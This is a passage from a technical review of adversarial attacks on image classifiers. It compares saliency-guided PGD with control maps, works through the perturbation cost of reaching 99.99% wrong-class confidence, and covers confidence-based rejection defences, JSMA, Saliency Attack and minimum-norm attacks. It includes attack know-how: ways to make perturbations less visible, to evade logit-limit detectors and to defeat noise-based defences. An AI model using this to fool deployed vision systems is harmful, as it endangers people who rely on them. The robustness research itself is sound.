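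Shirian and Vadaei then replaced the map with several controls. They used 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 500 from ImageNet. The random result is the average over five shuffles of the map. The last column shows the share of the total change that fell on the 10% of pixels the original map ranked most important.

| Version | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-100 success | ImageNet success | Share on top tenth, ImageNet |
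|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| Map without centring | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Random map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.6% |
| Inverted map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 10.4% |
| Smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 18.0% |
| Model's map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 19.0% |

On ImageNet, the random map raised the attack's success rate by 5.2 percentage points, and the model's map added another 7.6. So about 40% of the gain did not depend on information about which pixels mattered. That share was 43% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on CIFAR-100. Distributing the perturbation unevenly and choosing pixels well both helped.

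The random map contained no information about which pixels were important, yet the attack using it put 13.6% of its change on the most important tenth of the pixels, up from 10.5% without a map. The reward stopped the attack from spreading its budget evenly, and the loss gradient may then have directed more of that budget to useful pixels. This may be part of why the random map helped.

The inverted map is a less informative test than it appears, because the attack using it still placed 10.4% of its change on the most important tenth of pixels and so hardly avoided them. Its success rate on ImageNet was only 0.6 percentage points (three images) lower than that of the attack without a map, and it beat that attack on both CIFAR collections.

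A stronger preference for important pixels was not always better. On CIFAR-10, the success rate peaked at 20.6% with λ = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ = 1, even though the share of the change made to the top tenth of pixels kept rising. Results at a single setting, such as β = 50 in *CAMERAS*, therefore don't fully show how useful a map can be.

The better allocation also made the images score worse on every perceptual metric in the study. The table gives averages over four ImageNet models, with the range for the three comparison attacks (Auto-PGD with two losses and the Probability Margin Attack).

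| Measure | Attacks without a map | With the model's map |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change, in levels | 11.5 to 13.7 | 16.9 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| DISTS (lower is better) | 0.082 to 0.084 | 0.103 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.946 to 0.950 | 0.937 |

The pattern was the same when the researchers compared only images on which all the attacks had succeeded. For the same total change, concentrating the perturbation on important pixels made the attack stronger but, by these metrics, more visible. A guided attack with a smaller total change might succeed as often as the unguided one and be less visible, but the study did not test that.

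All the models in this study were trained or designed to resist attacks, whereas the ResNet-50 in *CAMERAS* was an ordinary classifier. The study's attacks were untargeted and used a plain gradient map. The results are strong evidence that a map can help some attacks, but only indirect evidence about enhanced PGD.

The comparison attacks were also poorly suited to an ℓ1 budget. ℓ1-APGD, a version of Auto-PGD designed for the ℓ1 norm, succeeded on 69.0% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs after the researchers adapted it to the same limits, while the saliency-guided attack succeeded on 36.0%. ℓ1-APGD also had a higher success rate on CIFAR-10 (32.6% versus 18.0%) and CIFAR-100 (49.2% versus 32.5%).

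ℓ1-APGD needs no saliency map. It concentrates its changes on influential pixels and adjusts during the attack how many it changes at each step. The map may therefore have helped largely by compensating for steps that spread the budget too evenly. Enhanced PGD could benefit in the same way if, as seems likely, it uses sign steps and its authors measured the result with the ℓ2 norm. A fair test should therefore also include steps designed for the ℓ2 norm.

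### Which explanation survives?

Confining the perturbation to part of the image does not explain the lower norm well on its own. Random masks increased the ℓ2 norm for four of Ozbulak and colleagues' six pairs of networks, and the linear calculation predicts a large increase. A random map helped under Shirian and Vadaei's ℓ1 budget, but the model's saliency map helped considerably more.

In every comparison that included a random control, attacking selected pixels worked better than attacking random ones, whether the pixels were selected by Integrated Gradients, by the clean gradient map or by their position in the centre of the image. None of these studies tested the CAMERAS map, though, and a square in the middle of the image might work nearly as well as that map.

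Most of the 56.5% reduction likely comes from the pressure toward a smaller perturbation. With a β of 50, the penalty probably applies almost everywhere, and Li and colleagues achieved an even larger reduction without a map, though at much lower confidence.

*AdvAD* (2025) suggests that a saliency map adds less to an attack that already makes only small changes to the image. Adding a class activation map to its attack improved imperceptibility slightly and kept the success rate at 100%.

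The map in enhanced PGD thus probably influences where the remaining noise falls more than how much of it there is.

### The missing experiment

The direct test is to keep enhanced PGD's objective and replace only the weights w in its penalty, β‖w ⊙ δ‖₂. Researchers could attack 1,000 random ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, with the same target classes and the same limit of 12/255 as in *CAMERAS*. They would need seven versions:

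| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD at several lower limits | whether the original limit was simply too generous |
| Equal weights on all pixels | the effect of penalising size |
| Weights from the image's CAMERAS map | enhanced PGD itself |
| Pixel ranking from another photograph's map | confinement to an irrelevant region |
| Reversed ranking from the CAMERAS map | whether unimportant pixels are worse |
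| Ranking by distance from the centre | whether the map beats a simple guess |
| Ranking by the gradient of the target logit minus the true logit | whether an attacker's gradient is a better guide |

The last four versions should use the same weights as the CAMERAS version, assigned to different pixels. Inverting the map by replacing Ψ with 1 − Ψ would make the comparison unfair because it could also change the overall strength of the penalty. If the average saliency is 0.2, for example, the average weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, making the penalty much weaker. Another photograph's map is a better control than scattered random scores because it keeps the smooth, connected regions of a real map.

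Each version with a penalty should run at nine values of β, from 0.005 to 50, and plain PGD at nine values of ε. For each image, the researchers would keep the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that gives the target class a probability of at least 99.99%. This rule prevents one version from winning only because it stops earlier or has a better-chosen β. All versions should use the same starting point, 200 steps and a step size that shrinks during the attack.

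Running everything with both sign steps and ℓ2 steps would take about 25 million gradient computations, roughly a fifth of the number in a standard 90-epoch training run of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Compute is therefore not a serious obstacle.

The results should include the share of images on which each version reached 99.99%. The norms should be compared only on images where all versions succeeded, to avoid the selection problem in Ozbulak and colleagues' comparison. If the ratio between two versions' norms has a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, 1,000 images would be enough to estimate the average ratio to within about 0.02.

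Suppose plain PGD's perturbations have an average ℓ2 norm of 10 and enhanced PGD's have an average of 4.35, a 56.5% reduction. If equal weights also give about 4.35, the size penalty explains the whole reduction. If equal weights give 8 and another photograph's map gives 7.5, the image's own map accounts for most of the reduction.

The map could still make the noise less visible at the same norm. A blind test could compare how often human viewers notice the noise in images from the equal-weight and CAMERAS versions, matched for both ℓ2 norm and fooling confidence. If the CAMERAS version concentrates its noise on salient pixels but viewers notice it just as often, the map has changed where the noise is without making it less visible.

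## What does high confidence in the wrong class cost?

Making a model nearly certain of a wrong class takes a larger perturbation than just making it wrong. If a network behaved linearly, raising its confidence in the wrong class from 50% to 99.99% could almost double the perturbation's size. The larger perturbation is more likely to fool other models and to still work after small changes to the image, but most of these purposes require far less than 99.99% confidence.

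Many robustness tests set no confidence requirement. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) distinguishes maximum-confidence attacks, which make the model as wrong as possible within a fixed perturbation limit, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses minimum-norm attacks and accepts any misclassification, however narrow. Enhanced PGD should both keep the perturbation small and reach 99.99% confidence.

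### How far is it from 50% to 99.99%?

Probabilities are a poor measure of this distance because they bunch together near 100%. Log-odds spread them out again. The log-odds of the target class t are

q = log(F_t / (1 − F_t)) = Z_t − log Σ_{i≠t} exp(Z_i)

Log-odds compare the target class with all the other classes combined. In the earlier example, the perturbed dog photograph had logits of 2.5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for airplane, so the log-odds of "cat" are 0.42.

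Suppose the target class has log-odds of −10 on the clean image (a probability of about 0.0045%), and these log-odds rise linearly with the perturbation's size.

| Fooling confidence | Log-odds | Rise needed | Size relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 12.20 | 1.22 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 14.60 | 1.46 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 16.91 | 1.69 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 19.21 | 1.92 |

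The perturbation needed for 99.99% confidence must therefore be 92% larger than the one for 50%, which lowers the PSNR by 5.7 decibels. The last 9.21 units of log-odds require the same extra perturbation wherever the attack starts, so the relative increase is smaller for a difficult target. If the target class starts at a probability of one in a billion, with log-odds of −20.7, the increase is only 44%.

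With many classes, the target class can also rank first with confidence well below 50%. An attacker who needs only a wrong answer can stop there, and compared with that, reaching 99.99% takes more extra effort than the table suggests.

Real networks are only roughly linear. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from clean images to their attacked versions, using 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The target logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But the lines ended at the attacked images, so the results give little information about what happens beyond them. The log-odds also depend on the other logits.

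Even if every logit were exactly linear, the log-odds would rise more and more slowly, because suppressing the strongest rival class leaves another that may need a different change. The extra perturbation would then be at least 92%. Pixels that reach the edge of the epsilon ball, or pure black or white, cannot change any further, so more perturbation is needed. But a network's gradient can grow along the way, which reduces the perturbation needed for the later part of the rise.

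### How does an attacker choose the confidence?

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this. It minimises the perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm plus a constant c times the margin loss

f(x + δ) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ)

The inner difference is the highest rival logit minus the target logit. With "cat" as the target, it is 4 − 2 = 2 for the clean dog photograph and 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 for the perturbed one. κ (kappa) is the lead the attacker wants the target class to have. Once the target leads by κ, the margin loss stays at −κ and its gradient is zero, so only the size term affects the perturbation. If that term shrinks the perturbation until the lead drops below κ, the margin loss takes effect again. The attack therefore settles at a lead of about κ.

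The log-odds differ from the lead because they also include the weaker rivals. With 1,000 classes, a κ of 9.21 guarantees a fooling confidence of only 90.9%, though the confidence reaches 99.99% if a single rival has nearly all the remaining probability. Guaranteeing 99.99% requires a κ of 16.1.

Targeted cross-entropy has no such stopping point, because the loss always falls as confidence in the target class rises, from 0.69 at 50% to 0.01 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. With its full-size steps, plain PGD keeps raising the confidence long after the prediction has changed.

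In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses on handwritten digits, attacks using cross-entropy needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of 4.35 to reach a random target class, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss. They attribute the difference to a gradient that is tiny at the clean image and then grows rapidly, so that no single constant c works for the whole search. Their explanation fits a loss based on the probability itself. The loss used here takes the logarithm of the probability, so its gradient is instead strong at the start and fades once the attack succeeds.

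### What do measured perturbations show?

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 and κ = 30 on small image classifiers, each trained with a standard algorithm, either SGD or Adam. The table includes the share of attacked images that also fooled a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start.

| Data, network and training | ℓ2 norm, κ = 0 | ℓ2 norm, κ = 30 | Ratio | Transfer, κ = 0 | Transfer, κ = 30 |
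|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, SGD | 0.178 | 0.991 | 5.6 | 3.9% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Adam | 0.141 | 0.265 | 1.9 | 3.1% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 with batch normalisation, SGD | 0.240 | 1.044 | 4.4 | 3.4% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 with batch normalisation, Adam | 0.201 | 0.462 | 2.3 | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, SGD | 0.134 | 0.956 | 7.1 | 4.5% | 82.8% |
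| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Adam | 0.113 | 0.295 | 2.6 | 5.3% | 36.2% |

A lead of 30 is far more than 99.99% confidence requires. If the norm rises at a constant rate with κ, a lead of 9.21 would make the perturbation 2.4 times as large for the first network in the table and 1.3 times as large for the second. The linear estimate of 1.92 lies between these. However, two points per network are too few to test the assumption of a constant rate, and none of these networks is the ImageNet ResNet-50 from *CAMERAS*, which reports its result at a single level of confidence.

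### The conflict inside enhanced PGD

Near 99.99% confidence, the two terms of enhanced PGD's objective conflict. The loss gradient at the target logit has shrunk from 0.5 at 50% confidence to 0.0001, while the penalty on non-salient changes has not weakened.

A simple model shows where the two terms balance. Write N for the weighted norm in the penalty, ‖δ ⊙ (1 − Ψ)‖₂, and suppose each unit of N raises the target's log-odds by a. A small increase in N then lowers the loss at a rate of (1 − F_t) · a and raises the penalty at a rate of β = 50. The objective is lowest where the two rates are equal:

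F_t = 1 − 50/a

| Log-odds gained per unit of N | Confidence at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 50 or less | no attack at all |
| 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99% |
| 500,000 | 99.99% |

Carlini and Wagner's results allow a rough guess at a. They needed an average ℓ2 norm of 2.22 to make Inception v3 predict the least likely class. If that class starts at one in a billion and ends near 50%, its log-odds rise by 20.7, or about 9 per unit of norm. At that rate, changing pixels with a saliency of 0 would never be worth the penalty. If the attack changed only equally effective pixels with a saliency of 0.9, N would be a tenth as large and a would be about 93, which gives a confidence of 46%.

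The confidence reached depends heavily on how the attack computes the penalty. Averaging the squared changes makes the penalty 388 times smaller, and the same two cases then reach about 98.6% and 99.9% confidence, still short of 99.99%.

Pixels with a saliency of exactly 1 are the exception, because changing them adds no penalty. An exact minimisation would therefore tend to undo the changes to other pixels and rely on these, or else result in lower confidence in the wrong class.

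This is a deduction from the printed objective. It does not contradict the reported result, because PGD with sign steps does not find the exact minimum, and an attack that stops when it first reaches 99.99% confidence may never settle at the balance point. *CAMERAS* states neither the pixel scale nor the stopping rule, so we cannot tell how strongly the conflict affected its perturbations.

An attacker could avoid the conflict by replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, whose gradient with respect to the logits stays the same size until the target class leads by κ. A large enough constant c would then keep the penalty from outweighing this gradient just before the attack reaches the chosen confidence.

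### Is 99.99% the same on every model?

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence but none of its predictions. For the perturbed dog photograph, the model predicts "cat" at every scale:

| Logits multiplied by | Dog, cat, airplane | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25, 1.5, 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2.5, 3, 0 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 25, 30, 0 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 50, 60, 0 | 99.995% |

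The scale of the logits also affects how much more perturbation high confidence requires. In the linear example, with a single rival class that starts 10 logits ahead of the target, the perturbation needed for 99.99% confidence is 92% larger than the one that changes the prediction. It is 9% larger if the model's owner multiplies the logits by 10, and 184% larger if the owner halves them. The perturbation that changes the prediction stays the same. Differences in scale may also explain why a κ of 30 required so much less extra perturbation on Ravikumar and colleagues' Adam-trained networks.

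Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, makes a network's logits larger. It trains the network on another network's probabilities, dividing the logits by a "temperature" T during training but not afterwards. The network learns logits about T times larger to compensate for the division. Carlini and Wagner found that with T = 100, the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The larger logits blocked older attacks by making gradients vanish, but the size of the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed was almost uncorrelated with T (−0.05).

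*CAMERAS* compares plain and enhanced PGD fairly in this respect because both attacked the same ResNet-50. Reaching 99.99% on another classifier could be much easier or harder.

Very high confidence also stops being informative, because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) attacked a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet-50 labelled it "radio". Three versions of the altered image all had a confidence of 1, but their highest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52.

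Such extreme logits can reveal an attack. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), the same researchers set a logit limit for each class that no genuine image in their data exceeded. For ResNet-50, 79% of the range of logit values that their attacks could reach was above the limit. This figure does not measure the share of attacks caught, and the researchers note that an attacker can easily evade the test by capping the logit.

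An attack that stops at 99.99% confidence may not need unusual logits, since it can lower the rival logits instead of raising the target's. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) suggests this is why its attacked digits had lower logits than clean ones.

### What does high confidence buy?

The best-supported benefit of high confidence is transfer, which matters to an attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradients. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The share of attacked images that also fooled the other rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. They needed κ = 40 to reach a similar rate against a defensively distilled network.

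*EAD* (2017) repeated the test on a distilled network, where the Carlini–Wagner attack reached its highest success rate, nearly 88%, also at κ = 40. The paper's own attack, which adds an ℓ1 penalty, reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. Larger values of κ could lower the success rate, possibly because the optimiser failed to find a perturbation that gave the wrong class such a large lead.

In Ravikumar and colleagues' table, both the transfer rate and the perturbation norm rose with the confidence parameter κ for every network. A larger perturbation might transfer better at any confidence. Their PGD attack on the first network, with a limit of 8/255, had an average ℓ2 norm of 1.41 and transferred in 90% of cases. Varying the confidence at a fixed norm would separate the two effects.

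The attacked model's confidence in the wrong class is a poor guide to how well the attack transfers to other models. Ozbulak and colleagues (2018) attacked VGG-16 and tested the images on ResNet-50. VGG-16's confidence reached 100% almost at once, but transfer kept improving as the attack continued. In a second experiment, they raised the model's output for two wrong classes together, and transfer again improved even though confidence stayed near 60%. They did not limit the perturbation's size, so here too part of the gain may come from larger changes.

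High confidence can also protect an attack from small changes to the image. At κ = 0 the target class barely leads, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that a slight further change may undo the attack. Even saving the image can undo it, because saving rounds each pixel to a whole intensity level.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with attacks tuned to make the smallest possible change, which reduced accuracy to zero. Adding noise to the attacked images, compressing them or reducing their number of colours restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, not far below the clean accuracies of 93.6% and 76.1%. They found that larger perturbations with higher confidence overcome such defences.

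An attacker who expects the defence can succeed with much less of that extra confidence. Dziedzic and Krishnan also designed attacks for a defender who adds one particular kind of random noise. Across six defences on CIFAR-10, these attacks reduced accuracy to between 3% and 47%, compared with about 85% for attacks designed for an undefended model.

### Can a defender use confidence to reject attacks?

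If a model tends to have low confidence on attacked images, it can refuse to classify any image whose confidence falls below a threshold. The attacker then has to push the model's confidence in the wrong class above that threshold. This gives ordinary networks little protection, because PGD easily makes them very confident in the wrong class.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train the network to be unsure of perturbed images. During training, PGD looks for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to give the perturbed image a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

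target = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

With ρ = 10 and ten classes, the network should give the true class a probability of 100% on a clean image, 41% when the perturbation is a tenth of the limit, and about 10% when it is half the limit. Ideally, the network will stay equally unsure about larger and different perturbations that it never saw in training.

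Stutz and colleagues chose the threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, the threshold was about 60%. The table shows the error rate among attacked images that pass the threshold. Models trained with ordinary adversarial training could also reject images.

| Data and attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
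|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ = 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ = 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 = 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.03 (as in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The method helped most against kinds of attack that were absent from training. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse against the attack used in training. It was also hard to test, because on SVHN the best single attack gave an error rate of 23.6%, and the error rate reached 39.1% only when seven attacks were combined, with many restarts.

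Later work found weaknesses. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that training adjusts the probability of the true class, whereas the threshold applies to the highest probability, which on a misclassified image belongs to a wrong class. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) criticised the usual measure of such defences, which counts an image as safe if the model classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every attacked version. A model can therefore score well by rejecting slightly perturbed images that it could have classified.

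A 60% confidence threshold corresponds to log-odds of only 0.41. In the linear example, passing it requires a perturbation 4% larger than the one needed to reach 50%, while reaching 99.99% confidence in the wrong class requires one 92% larger. The attack is difficult because the training makes even moderate confidence in a wrong class hard to reach.

Rejection also lets an attacker aim to stop the model from answering. On handwritten digits with perturbations of up to 0.4, Chen and colleagues found that the calibrated model kept 75.5% of images safe by the usual measure. But for 99.3% of the test images, a perturbation of at most 0.02 could make it refuse to answer. If the model reads traffic signs for a self-driving car, such a refusal might require a person to take over.

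## What other ways are there to make PGD perturbations less visible?

An attacker can restrict where the noise goes, use less of it, or measure its size in a way that better matches human vision. On ordinary classifiers, the evidence is strongest for using less noise. PGD-Imp, which stops soon after the prediction changes, makes ResNet-50 misclassify every image in a standard test set while changing each pixel value by at most one level out of 255. But the wrong class ends up only slightly ahead, whereas enhanced PGD raises the model's confidence in it to 99.99%.

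### Changing only a few pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2015, changes a small number of pixels by large amounts. The Jacobian is the table of gradients of every class's output with respect to every pixel value. For a target class t, JSMA gives pixel value i the score

S_i = |∂F_t/∂x_i| · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

The map sets a pixel's score to zero if increasing that pixel's value would lower the target's output or raise the total output of the other classes. Unlike a CAMERAS map, it marks the pixels that would help the attacker, whether or not they support the current prediction.

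The rule can still reject useful pixels. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the "airplane" logit by 1.0 and lowers the "dog" logit by 0.5, while brightening another raises "airplane" by 3.0 and "dog" by 0.1. The second pixel closes almost twice as much of the gap between the classes, but it scores zero because it also raises the "dog" logit. The problem disappears if F stands for softmax probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so the two factors are always equal in size, and the score is the square of the target probability's gradient.

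JSMA compares pairs of pixels and changes two at a time. A 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs, which makes the attack impractical for ImageNet. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full table with two gradients, one for lowering the current class and one for raising the others. It rescales the gradients, adds them, and changes the highest-scoring pixels. It also tries pushing toward several of the most likely wrong classes in turn to find an easy error. The table shows the untargeted success rates on ResNet-18.

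| Data | Pixels changed | Random pixels | JSMA | FastJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 1,024 | 7.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 1,024 | 15.3% | 43.9% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet | 196 of 50,176 | 3.0% | out of memory | 54.9% |

FastJSMA was about 35 times as fast as JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100. The comparison with randomly chosen pixels shows that the choice of pixels matters a great deal, although FastJSMA's ImageNet perturbations also had an 18% larger ℓ2 norm than the random ones.

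A perturbation that changes few pixels can still be easy to see. FastJSMA's average ℓ2 norm on ImageNet was 9.19. Spread evenly over the three colour values of 196 pixels, that is a change of about 97 levels per value. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows a photograph in which an attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, yet the changes are clearly visible.

### Searching a salient region without gradients

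Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, combine a salient region with a search for the smallest useful change inside it. Their black-box attack cannot compute a gradient map. A separate network, trained to find the main object in any picture, marks the salient region R instead. The attack then solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), where δ_i is −ε, 0 or +ε inside R, and 0 outside

Here L is a margin loss, and the search has four steps:

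1. Divide the image into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Try adding and subtracting ε in the salient part of each block, and rank the blocks by their effect on the loss.
3. Take the best block, divide it into smaller ones, and reverse the sign of the change in each to see whether the loss rises further.
4. Continue with the next-best blocks, then start again with smaller blocks, until the model is wrong or the attack has used all its queries.

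Dai and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 0.05, about 13 levels. They measured visibility with most apparent distortion (MAD), a perceptual metric where lower is better, and treated perturbations scoring 30 or less as basically imperceptible. The table gives results for a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Parsimonious Attack, like Square Attack, is a black-box method that normally changes the whole image.

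| Attack | Success | Success with MAD ≤ 30 | Pixels changed | ℓ2 norm | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 25.4 | 57.7 |
| Square Attack, salient region only | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 14.6 | 38.7 |
| Parsimonious Attack | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100.0% | 22.2 | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious Attack, salient region only | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 13.5 | 45.4 |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 3.6 | 12.6 |

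Restricting Square Attack to the salient region lowered its ℓ2 norm by 43%. Applying equally strong noise to only a third of the pixels would lower the norm by 41%, so the smaller area explains nearly all of the reduction. The same restriction lowered Parsimonious Attack's average MAD, but slightly fewer of its successful images fell under the threshold.

To separate the region from the search, Dai and colleagues ran their own attack on 1,000 images with three different regions:

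| Region searched | Success | Average queries | ℓ2 norm | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient pixels | 93.6% | 1,958 | 3.71 | 12.9 |
| Whole image | 95.5% | 2,563 | 3.84 | 16.4 |
| Non-salient pixels | 78.2% | 3,128 | 4.94 | 21.6 |

Restricting the search to the salient region lowered the ℓ2 norm by only 3% compared with searching the whole image, but it lowered MAD by 21%. Part of both differences could come from the 2% of images on which only the unrestricted search succeeded. Still, almost all of the reduction in perturbation size comes from the careful search, while the restriction mainly improves the perceptual score. Enhanced PGD's map may have the same effect, though this experiment used a different kind of map and no gradients.

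### Hard masks, multiplied steps and soft penalties

Saliency Attack uses a hard mask. Another option is to multiply each PGD step by the map, so that salient pixels change faster. Xia, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhance Stealthiness and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, a 2024 conference paper, use the update

x ← x + λwα · M ⊙ sign(g)

where M takes the highest class activation score that three networks give each pixel, g is a gradient with momentum, and λ and w adjust the overall strength. The saliency-guided step in *MS-GAGA* has the same form but uses a gradient map from a single network.

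A multiplied step delays changes to the less salient pixels without preventing them. Consider two pixels with saliencies of 0.9 and 0.1, a limit of 8 levels and a step size of 2 levels. If the gradient always favours brightening both, they change as follows:

| Method | Salient pixel, 4 steps | Other pixel, 4 steps | Salient pixel, 40 steps | Other pixel, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
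| Hard mask | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Multiplied step | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |

After 40 steps, the multiplied attack produces the same perturbation as plain PGD, so it must use few steps or stop early. Enhanced PGD's soft penalty does not lose its effect this way, because it can push changes back toward zero.

Xia and colleagues tested their attack on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, using ResNet-50 to compute the gradients. The success rates are averages over 13 networks. VMI-FGSM, the strongest attack they compared theirs with, adds momentum to the sign step and corrects it with gradients from nearby images.

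| Attack | Average success | PSNR | SSIM | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49% | 29.6 dB | 0.81 | 13.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 71% | 29.4 dB | 0.81 | 13.5 |
| With class activation maps | 71% | 30.1 dB | 0.85 | 12.6 |

At equal success, perturbations made with the maps had a 7% lower ℓ2 norm. The paper's column shows a 13% reduction, but its values match the reported mean squared errors only if they are squared lengths, so this report's table gives their square roots. In a targeted test where both attacks averaged 65% success, the reduction was 18%. The paper also lists largest changes of about 0.28 for every attack, more than four times the stated limit. That would make sense if the researchers measured them after standardising the pixel values.

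Multiplying each step by a gradient-based saliency map can also weaken an attack. The guided attack in *MS-GAGA* fooled a ResNet-50 detector of AI-generated images 43.8% of the time, with an average SSIM of 0.82. The paper's other attack, which uses no saliency map, succeeded 98.2% of the time with an SSIM of 0.68. The two attacks also differ in their momentum and in the number of substitute networks, so the map is not the only possible cause. The printed formula probably contributes to the lower success rate because it does not rescale the map. If the map's largest entry is 0.01, no step can exceed 0.01α.

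A hard mask has the opposite weakness, because a bad choice of pixels is permanent. Zhong and Liu's *Sparse-PGD* lets the attack learn the mask as it runs. The perturbation is δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds the size of each change and m is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 for the rest. Each step updates p with the sign of the gradient and adjusts a score for every pixel. The k pixels with the highest scores form the next mask. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the model still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores. It can therefore drop pixels that turn out to be useless, unlike an attack that uses a fixed map of the clean image. But p is limited only by the range of valid pixel values, so the chosen pixels may change conspicuously.

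### Stopping at the decision boundary

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* introduces a minimum-norm attack that works like PGD but adjusts ε as it goes. In its untargeted form, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to Z_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} Z_j(x + δ) < 0

The left side of the condition is the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class. The attack alternates between setting the limit and moving the perturbation:

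1. Until the attack first succeeds, set ε to the current size of δ plus an estimate of the remaining distance: the lead divided by the size of its gradient.
2. After that, multiply ε by 1 − γ if the model is wrong and by 1 + γ if it is right.
3. Move δ along the gradient that reduces the lead, and project it onto the ball of radius ε.
4. Reduce γ and the step size, and repeat. At the end, return the smallest successful perturbation.

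For example, suppose δ has an ℓ2 length of 0.3, "dog" leads by 2 logits, and the gradient of that lead has length 10. The attack sets ε to 0.3 + 2/10 = 0.5. If it succeeds with that limit and γ is 0.05, it next tries 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A later version, described in *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with no limit on the size of δ so that it can explore freely in its first steps.

The 2021 paper compared the attack with PGD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, giving each attack 1,000 queries per image. The table shows success rates at equal limits.

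| Norm and limit | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, minimum-norm | VGG, PGD | VGG, minimum-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The ℓ∞ limit here is only a tenth of one 8-bit pixel level. Ordinary networks are so fragile that this fooled them on about half of the images, but saving such an image as a normal 8-bit file would round the whole perturbation away.

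PGD-Imp, whose effect on the norm an earlier section described, takes rounding into account. It starts from the clean image and uses steps that grow steadily and add up to ε:

α_t = η_t · ε / Σ_s η_s, with η_t rising in a straight line from near 0 to 1

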